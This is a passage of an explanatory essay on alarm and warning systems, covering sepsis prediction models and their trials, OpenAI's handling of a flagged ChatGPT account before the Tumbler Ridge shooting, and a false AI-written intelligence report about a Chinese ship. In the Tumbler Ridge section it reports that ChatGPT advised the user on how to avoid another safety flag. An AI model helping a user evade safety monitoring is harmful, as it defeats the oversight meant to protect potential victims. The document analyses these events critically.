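Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a competing system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). After an alert, a doctor or nurse assesses the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of the system's effect on patients. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics.

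The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for known differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14% and 18%. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it saved one life for every 30 patients.

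Quick responses to the alerts may not have caused the better outcomes, because patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that a late response may be a sign of an overstretched team, whose patients would do worse with or without an alert. The bias could also run the other way if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look most ill, which would make quick responses seem less useful than they are.

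The comparison also leaves out patients without an alert, so it measures the value of responding quickly to an alert, not the value of having TREWS. Some of the doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have noticed the sepsis just as soon without it.

In May 2026 Bayesian Health (2026), which sells TREWS, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system. As CIDRAP explains, this type of clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance doesn't show whether the alerts save lives.

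Several hospitals have also reported fewer deaths after introducing other alarms. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency nurses began using an AI alert. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients in London. Hospitals that install an alarm often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so these results cannot show how much the alarm itself contributed.

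### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials show more clearly that alerts can speed up treatment. In one American emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, made almost no difference. Doctors treated 39.0% of patients early with the alerts and 38.9% without them.

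The effect on deaths is harder to measure. In the trial of reminders, software detected when treatment for suspected sepsis was at risk of falling behind schedule, and the researchers randomly either sent the doctor a page or withheld it. Doctors ordered the full recommended care for 29.6% of the 670 patients they were paged about, compared with 21.1% of the 707 in the other group. Death rates were almost equal, at 8.4% and 8.3% respectively.

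The study had too few patients to show whether the reminders affected survival. Its result is compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths to 3 points more. If the reminders had reduced deaths by 18.7%, like a quick response to TREWS, the difference would have been about 1.6 points. Detecting that reliably would have taken around 4,500 patients in each group.

A much larger trial, SCREEN, ran sepsis alerts silently on hospital wards and then made them visible to staff in stages. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of 29,442 patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts, and 3.1% of 30,613 without. These raw rates are a poor measure of the alerts' effect because wards switched to visible alerts over a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic. After correcting for time and for differences between wards, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced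 deaths by about 15%. This is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it depends on that correction and provides little evidence about whether a different alert would do the same.

Some newer trials will not answer the question either. One trial of an AI sepsis score, listed by Syfrah, began enrolling patients in February 2026. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after the score rises.

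### The revised Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and it beat the original in all four. To compare the health systems, they set the cut-off in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

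| Health system | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 15 | 20% |

An alarm was much stronger evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms were true because sepsis was rarer there. The cut-off also varied, so a score of 20 would have set off the alarm in Michigan, where the cut-off was 14, but not at Emory, where it was 37. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's cut-off or error rates.

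These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

For the patients the new model did catch, the median alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. Unlike the original model, it kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before those orders.

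### More alarms than staff can answer

The predictive values in the table count each hospital visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so staff may see many alarms about one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, they found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in three Boston-area hospitals. There were 6 false alarms for each true one when counting hospital stays, and 24 when counting scores.

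People who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the original Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload. The share of false alarms cannot fully explain the low response. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists accepted 48% of alerts, although only about 9% led to a cancer diagnosis, slightly below the 12% of Epic alarms that were true in Michigan. PRAIM's radiologists saw alerts on fewer than 1% of scans, whereas the Epic model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays. The two settings differ in many ways, and PRAIM's software prompted radiologists to respond immediately, but people probably tolerate false alarms better when alarms are rare.

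Limited time also changes where the cut-off should be. Suppose the model divides a hospital's 1,000 patients into three groups, and checking a patient is worthwhile whenever the chance of sepsis is above 5%.

| Risk score | Patients | With sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Medium | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Low | 800 | 8 | 1% |

If the hospital considers each patient separately, it should check everyone in the top two groups, so it sets the alarm to go off for all 200. If the staff have time for only 100 checks and take the alarms as they come, they will find about 14 of the 28 cases. If the hospital raises the cut-off so that only 100 alarms go off, the staff will check all 40 high-risk patients and 60 of the others, and find about 18. Checking one patient now means not checking another, so a patient with a 6% chance of sepsis, who would be worth checking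 on a quiet day, is not worth checking on this one.

Alarm fatigue could cause staff to miss more cases than the shortage of time would. If staff answered 13% of the 200 alarms regardless of the score, they would find about 4 cases. If the alarm went off only for the 40 high-risk patients and staff always answered it, they would find 12.

Many hospitals try to reduce the burden by muting further alarms about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alarms, and they recommend muting. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the model's performance fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a premature alarm, which then mutes the ones that would have come at the right time. They tested the model without tuning it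 to their hospitals, so muting might harm a tuned version less. A hospital should still test the mute along with the model, and could let a sharp rise in a patient's risk score override it.

A quick check between the alarm and the doctor may work better, such as the short bedside assessment by a nurse that Wong and colleagues suggest. Alarms could also go to people whose job is to answer them. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a hospital alert that automatically called the emergency response team when patients were deteriorating for any reason. Mortality was lower with the system, but the team had more calls to answer, and the study did not randomise patients.

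### How a response changes the record

To improve its alarm system, a hospital has to know which alarms were true, but treatment can make a true alarm look false. If doctors give antibiotics after a true alarm and the infection clears before it damages any organ, the patient never develops sepsis. The record then shows an alarm and no sepsis, as it would if the patient had been healthy.

A false alarm can also end up in the record as a true one. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alarm prompts doctors to do both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection, the patient will meet the definition of sepsis because of the alarm.

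If there is no alarm and nobody suspects an infection, doctors don't order a culture. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore doesn't count as a case, and the lack of an alarm looks correct. The table combines these errors for 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis unless treated early.

| Patients | Number | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, sepsis on the way | 60 | Early treatment prevents it in 20 | 40 true alarms, 20 false |
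| Alarm, no sepsis | 180 | 10 meet the definition because of the response | 10 true alarms, 170 false |
| No alarm, sepsis on the way | 40 | Nobody investigates 10 | 30 misses, 10 correct silences |
| No alarm, no sepsis | 720 | Nothing | 720 correct silences |

The alarm's real sensitivity is 60%, and 25% of its warnings are true. The recorded figures are 62.5% and 21%, which are close to the real ones only because the errors happen to offset one another. If treatment improved and prevented sepsis in 40 of the 60 patients instead of 20, the recorded figures would fall to 50% and 12.5%. The alarm would seem to be getting worse while it was helping to prevent more cases, and a hospital that relied on the record might switch it off.

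Wong and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant change. That is somewhat reassuring, but prevented cases and wrongly added ones could cancel out. All four health systems had also been using the original model's alarms, so the earlier rates had the same problem. Hospitals tune the new model on past patients, and if staff treated some of those patients because of an alarm, the model can learn from records distorted by that treatment.

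### Silent alarms, withheld alarms and audits

The simplest remedy is to run the model without showing anyone its scores. Doctors then treat patients as they would have anyway, and the alarms cannot affect the outcome. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised Epic model this way, as did Dutta and colleagues, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Silent testing is easy to defend before a hospital starts using an alarm, when nobody knows whether it helps, but harder to defend afterwards. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models silently, but the hospitals already relied on them for patient care.

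Silent testing still misses sepsis cases that nobody investigates, and its results still depend on how sepsis is defined. In the Massachusetts data, the share of visits with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% under three official definitions.

Once an alarm is in use, a hospital can withhold some of its alerts at random, as the trial of reminders did. It can then see what happens to patients when nobody responds to the alarm, and compare them with patients whose alerts were shown to measure what responding achieves. Patients whose alerts are withheld still get ordinary care, and their doctors may notice the sepsis themselves.

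Withholding alerts as an experiment is ethically difficult because it does the most harm when the alarm works. If one alarm in five is true and a prompt response reduces deaths among those patients by 3.3 percentage points, as the TREWS figures suggest, about one more patient dies for every 150 alerts withheld. A hospital might accept that risk while the benefit is in real doubt, since the result could affect patients at hundreds of other hospitals, but it would need to stop once the evidence was clear. It could also withhold alerts only for patients near the alarm's cut-off, for whom a response matters least. Very few people would accept the same experiment with warnings of a violent attack, and those warnings are too rare for the experiment to be informative.

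Another method, which doesn't require withholding anything, compares patients who score just below the cut-off with those who score just above it. The two groups are nearly the same, but only the second sets off the alarm. Gallo and colleagues used this method to study an alert that brought a nurse and a doctor together to discuss a deteriorating patient. At the cut-off, the alert reduced the share of patients who went on to need more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. This result applies only to borderline patients and is not direct evidence about those with the highest scores.

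Hospitals can look for missed cases by having doctors review the records of a random sample of patients who never set off the alarm. If 1% of such patients had sepsis, a review of 1,000 records would find about 10 cases, enough to reveal a serious problem but too few for a precise miss rate. Language models may make larger audits affordable. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial of models that assess the quality of sepsis care from patients' records in near real time.

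An audit can only use what staff wrote down or measured, so if nobody drew blood at the time, reviewers cannot find out later what a test would have shown. Hospitals could ask a random sample of unflagged patients to consent to an extra blood test. The discomfort is small, but most of these patients would not benefit, and blood cultures would still miss some infections.

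## Flagged ChatGPT conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user for discussing gun violence. The staff who reviewed the account had little more than text to go on, whereas a doctor who gets a sepsis alarm can examine the patient. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

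### From the first flag to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After the automated system detected the account, reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They found a violation but not "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral.

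About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Company leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the authorities.

The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, then opened a second account. OpenAI has software meant to catch banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that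 OpenAI contacted them after the attack (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

In September 2026 *Mother Jones* published the first detailed description of the conversations. The magazine reported that OpenAI banned the first account for discussion of an attack on a famous shopping mall, and that ChatGPT later advised the user on how to avoid another flag (Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). Its reporter says he reviewed large parts of the chat history. He also asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account but got no answer, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

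### Claims in the lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. In September, people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints. British Columbia then filed its own suit in California (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The main disputes are over who made the decision and whether the ban meant anything.

| Issue | What the victims and families claim | What OpenAI says |
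|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' view | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The account did not meet the standard for a referral |
| Who decided | The team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and Altman approved | Lehane had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role |
| The ban | OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account | The company tries to detect users who return, and missed this one |

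The claim about Lehane has the weakest support of these so far. The complaint that Bond quotes makes it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. In Claims Journal (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies it and says the investigators report to him. The claim that some staff wanted to call the police has better support, because journalists reported it before anyone sued. The claim about the ban comes from the complaints, which Futurism quotes.

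British Columbia also asserts that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Nobody can confirm this from the chat logs, because it depends on what the police would have found and done. The province does not have the logs, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to provide them. The RCMP says every company it asked for information complied.

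### What counted as a reason to call the police

O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI's earlier criteria gave a lot of weight to whether a user had discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company had since made them "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing all three. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

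OpenAI's public wording has also changed. In 2025, in a passage quoted by Al-Sibai, the company said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that the company does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. Both versions use the word "imminent", which does not easily describe an attack that came eight months after the flag.

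O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of February 26. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because old cases that fell just short of the previous threshold may meet a lower one. If OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Solomon later asked for a similar review of every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

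Canadian ministers had already summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to change the law. The company promised them a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, The Logic reports. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy, describes talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. In September, the province's attorney general also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

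The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that the bill would require chatbot companies to take emergency measures in a crisis. According to a critical Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a company would have to interrupt a conversation in which a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and refer the user to a crisis service. It would also have to disclose any criteria it had for telling the police, but the bill does not set those criteria. The bill had not become law by early December, when *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) described the debate over it.

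### What reviewers cannot learn from text

OpenAI's reviewers could check what the user had written, how often, and whether it broke the rules. They could look for a pattern across conversations, such as a shift from talking about violence in general to talking about a particular place. They might also have had the user's email address and rough location.

The same words can come from a novelist, a teenager trying to be shocking, someone with intrusive thoughts, or someone planning a murder. The information needed to tell them apart is mostly outside the conversation. Police can look up whether anyone at the address has a gun licence, whether officers have been called there before, and whether another person has reported a threat. They can talk to relatives or the school, and with enough evidence they can ask a judge for a search warrant. A technology company can't do any of this or send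 someone to visit the user.

A referral therefore works more like the MRI scan in the Swedish breast cancer trial than like surgery, because it lets police test the warning in ways the company cannot. The first steps can also be mild, since officers can check their records without contacting the user.

Banning the account was a poor substitute because, although it denied the user one tool, it also ended the conversations that would have shown whether the danger was growing. A company that decides to wait needs a way to keep monitoring the user. OpenAI lost track of the user when its software failed to recognise the second account, so in practice its decision was closer to ignoring the warning than to waiting.

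### Ten thousand false flags

Mass attacks are so rare that even very good software would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has a billion users and 100 of them plan an attack in a given year. The software flags 90% of the planners and only one in 100,000 of everyone else.

It would then raise 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so 0.9% of its flags would be true. This share is low because the odds before the flag were one in ten million, even though the likelihood ratio is 90,000, compared with 20 for the dam warning.

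Human review can improve these figures a lot. Suppose lenient reviewers refer 80% of flagged planners and 5% of other flagged users, while strict reviewers, who require clear signs of an imminent attack, refer 40% and 0.5% respectively.

| Rule | Planners referred, out of 100 | Mistaken referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every flag | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Refer after lenient review | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |
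| Refer after strict review | 36 | 50 | 42% |

The strict rule looks best in the last column, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the planners. To choose between the two kinds of review, the company should look at the users whom only the lenient reviewers would refer. Of these 486 users, 36 (7.4%) are planning an attack.

These reviewers may be more accurate than real ones. Real reviewers read the same text as the software, so realistic fiction could mislead both, just as some harmless tissue misleads both radiologists and AI. Reviewers can still recognise many screenplays, history essays and song lyrics, and ruling those out is easier than working out which of the remaining users mean what they write.

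### The cost of a mistaken referral

Armed police may come to an innocent person's home because of something they typed in private. Al-Sibai reports that critics of OpenAI's policy particularly feared that police might harm someone in a mental health crisis, and that pranksters might use the system for "swatting", tricking the police into sending an armed team to someone else's home.

A referral can do damage even when the police handle it properly. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor during the pandemic. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore his account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of photographs.

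To see how such costs affect the threshold, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mistaken referral does $50,000 of harm on average, counting police time, distress and a small risk of injury. An attack does $100 million of harm, and referring someone who is planning one has a 10% chance of preventing it. The chance is low because some people who plan attacks would never carry them out, and police would fail to stop some of the others. A correct referral is then worth $10 million on average, and the action threshold is 50,000 divided by 10,050,000, or about 0.5%.

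On these figures, the company should choose lenient review. The extra users that lenient reviewers refer have a 7.4% chance of planning an attack, well above the threshold, while the users they clear have a chance of about 0.2%. Strict review would be the better choice only if a mistaken referral cost more than $800,000.

The result depends much more on the software's false-alarm rate. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, it would raise a million false flags. The same lenient reviewers would then refer about 50,000 innocent people along with the 72 planners, so only 0.14% of their referrals would be correct, which is below the threshold. Strict reviewers would refer about 5,000 innocent people and 36 planners, so 0.7% of their referrals would be correct, just above the threshold. Whether OpenAI's old standard was too strict therefore depends partly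 on an error rate that outsiders don't know.

### What the law asks of therapists

Psychotherapists faced the same decision long before chatbots. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided that he was rational, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

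In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. Psychiatrists had objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court answered that therapists need only use reasonable skill, and that Tarasoff's parents alleged that her killer's therapists had predicted the violence. Some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to call the police, and a company similarly cannot easily argue that danger is unpredictable if its own reviewers predicted it.

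The case also shows that contacting the police may not be enough to prevent a killing, because the psychologist did contact them and the killing still happened.

A 1985 California statute later narrowed the duty, limiting a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality where there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the danger was of death or serious injury, and it was imminent. OpenAI's old criteria resembled these rules. But the Canadian court read "imminent" broadly, as describing a threat that creates a sense of urgency, even if the violence may be some way off.

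Therapists also have far better evidence than OpenAI's reviewers. They meet the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and often know the patient's history. Even so, their predictions are weak. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed 357 patients from a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians thought likely to be violent, and 357 similar patients who had not raised this concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group were violent, compared with 36% of the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

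Structured questionnaires do not clearly do better. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) combined studies of these tools, mostly used on prisoners and psychiatric patients. The tools designed to predict violence flagged 92% of the people who went on to be violent, but also 64% of those who did not. The ratio of these two rates is again about 1.4.

If OpenAI's reviewers were no better than the clinicians, review would raise the chance that a flagged user is planning an attack only from 0.9% to about 1.2%. That estimate is probably too low. Lidz and colleagues studied people already in a psychiatric crisis, many of whom were violent, so few of the cases were easy. Most false flags on a chatbot are likely easier to dismiss. But after reviewers dismiss those, the remaining cases are more like the ones clinicians find hard to judge.

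### Whether companies should refer more users

The argument for a lower threshold is that an unnecessary record check does far less harm than a massacre, and that neither the company nor the police can judge the danger well alone. The company may be the only one to have seen the threat, while the police hold the records that would make sense of it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at these systems are those who profit from them. A company loses users if it seems to spy on them, but strangers bear most of the harm from an attack it fails to report. Marple wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

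Critics reply that a duty with heavy penalties would lead companies to report too many users. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, makes this argument against Bill C-34 in the Epoch Times article. Companies could be fined up to 3% of their worldwide revenue but would face little penalty for reporting an innocent user, so they would pass doubtful cases to the police to protect themselves. Police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Neilson also expects people to avoid discussing crime, extremism or their own mental health. The bill does not require companies to tell the police, so his prediction depends on how companies respond to its vague duties.

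The most serious objection is that people might stop confiding in the chatbot, which could defeat the purpose of referrals. In the invented example, lenient review finds 72 planners and strict review finds 36. If the lenient policy led half of all planners to keep quiet, or to move to an AI model running on their own computer, it would also find only 36. The company would then make 450 more mistaken referrals a year without finding any more planners. People with violent thoughts but no plan might also stop talking to a chatbot that could have calmed them or sent them to a doctor.

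A little evidence from therapy suggests such an effect. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped disclosing violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is a reason for concern, but it is too uncertain to rely on, because states differ in many other ways and a 5% rise seems large for a rule that affects so few killings directly. It also may not apply to chatbots, since many users might not know the referral policy, and Van Rootselaar apparently went on discussing violence with ChatGPT after a ban.

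The burden on police is, in principle, easier to estimate. A few hundred referrals a year worldwide would be manageable, but 50,000 would compete for police time with other reports of danger, many of them from people who know the suspect. Officers who see too many false referrals may also stop taking them seriously, as clinicians may with sepsis alarms.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no count of users referred to the police over threatened violence, though it reports 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests for data, up from 10 in the previous half-year's report, but governments sent those requests to OpenAI. Bill C-34 would help a little. For social media services, the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require companies to state how many times they notified the police and in what circumstances, though the public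 version would omit the circumstances. A count of referrals would be more useful if police also reported how many turned out to involve a real plan.

Even then, the record would be hard to interpret. A police visit that prevents violence may leave a case that looks like a false alarm, as can happen when sepsis is treated early.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

Everyone who reads about the flagged account now knows that a shooting followed, which makes their judgment prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, tested this bias using a similar case about a therapist treating a possibly dangerous patient. Participants who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent than those who read the same facts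 without that outcome.

Two weeks after the shooting, Eby said that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it, according to The Associated Press (2026). OpenAI did have an opportunity to pass on a warning, but whether it was unreasonable not to do so depends on how the account looked in June 2025 beside the others that reviewers were handling. The account should have stood out if employees had urged a police referral for only five accounts that year, but it may have looked like all the rest if they had urged 5,000 referrals. OpenAI knows how many referrals employees urged, and a court may be able to obtain that number.

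Some of the evidence against OpenAI's decision not to refer the account was available before the attack. Employees had reportedly recommended a referral. A rule requiring the text to include a target, means and timing was also open to criticism at the time, since people rarely write out a full plan. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence, because the company wrote its letter after the attack and under threat of legislation.

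The shooting is some evidence about how safe the referral standard was. If a company expected fewer than one in 100,000 unreferred cases to end in a killing, it should raise that estimate after seeing one among a few hundred. But a year without an attack would not have shown that the old standard was safe, because attacks are rare under any standard.

OpenAI could test its criteria more fairly by giving reviewers a large set of old flagged conversations, including those from this case, with the names and outcomes removed. The reviewers would have to be people who had not followed the news about the case, since the press has described the conversations. If most of them picked out the account while referring few others, the company had a usable warning in 2025 and set its threshold too high. If they could find it only by referring thousands of harmless users, the text did not contain enough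 information to act on.

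## The false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship

OpenAI did not pass its warning to the police, who could have investigated it. In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly came close to making the opposite mistake when it prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with AI.

### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on September 18. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military then planned to intercept the ship. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel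 were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that an analyst had used AI to produce it and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

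Menon (2026) notes in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, whether the cargo was a threat, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. CNN also did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The two most quoted phrases about the report, "entirely false" and "almost started a war", come from a single source.

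The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions before publication. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that it defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence later that day. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for independent inspectors to have unrestricted access to examine the incident. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they call it only a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a falsehood that a language model presents as fact.

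The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. AI's role in the strike is disputed. Albergotti (2026) had reported in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error for the deaths of more than 150 people at a school.

### How the finding lost its origin

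When the chatbot answered, the analyst could still have asked which line of the manifest or which intercepted message supported the conclusion. Once the conclusion was in a finished report, readers could no longer see that it came from a chatbot. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Readers trust that format because producing it used to require a trained person to go through the sources, but AI can now produce it without anyone doing that work.

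We can only infer what each reader assumed. The analyst may have assumed that the chatbot had read the manifest correctly. Officers who received the report would have assumed that the analyst had checked it, and the people planning the boarding would have assumed that those officers had asked questions. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but ten officers who believe the same report provide no more evidence than one, which is an extreme case of correlated errors.

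Intelligence agencies had trouble verifying reports before they had chatbots. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. He had made up his claims, and the Americans who used them had not been able to question him.

When readers don't know where findings come from, they can act on bad reports or ignore good ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standard report is right 80% of the time if an analyst has checked the sources, and 10% of the time if the analyst has only passed on a chatbot's conclusion. If one report in 20 is unchecked and nobody can tell which, readers should give every report a 76.5% chance of being right. A commander who boards ships whenever that chance is above 50% will act on all of them, including the unchecked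 ones. If half of all reports are unchecked, the chance falls to 45%, and the commander will stop acting even on checked reports.

The share of unchecked reports could well grow. The Pentagon aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff under a January 2026 strategy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. People who can check reports may also be scarce. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, as saying that targeting declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017. He still sees no excuse for a command that fails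 to verify its intelligence.

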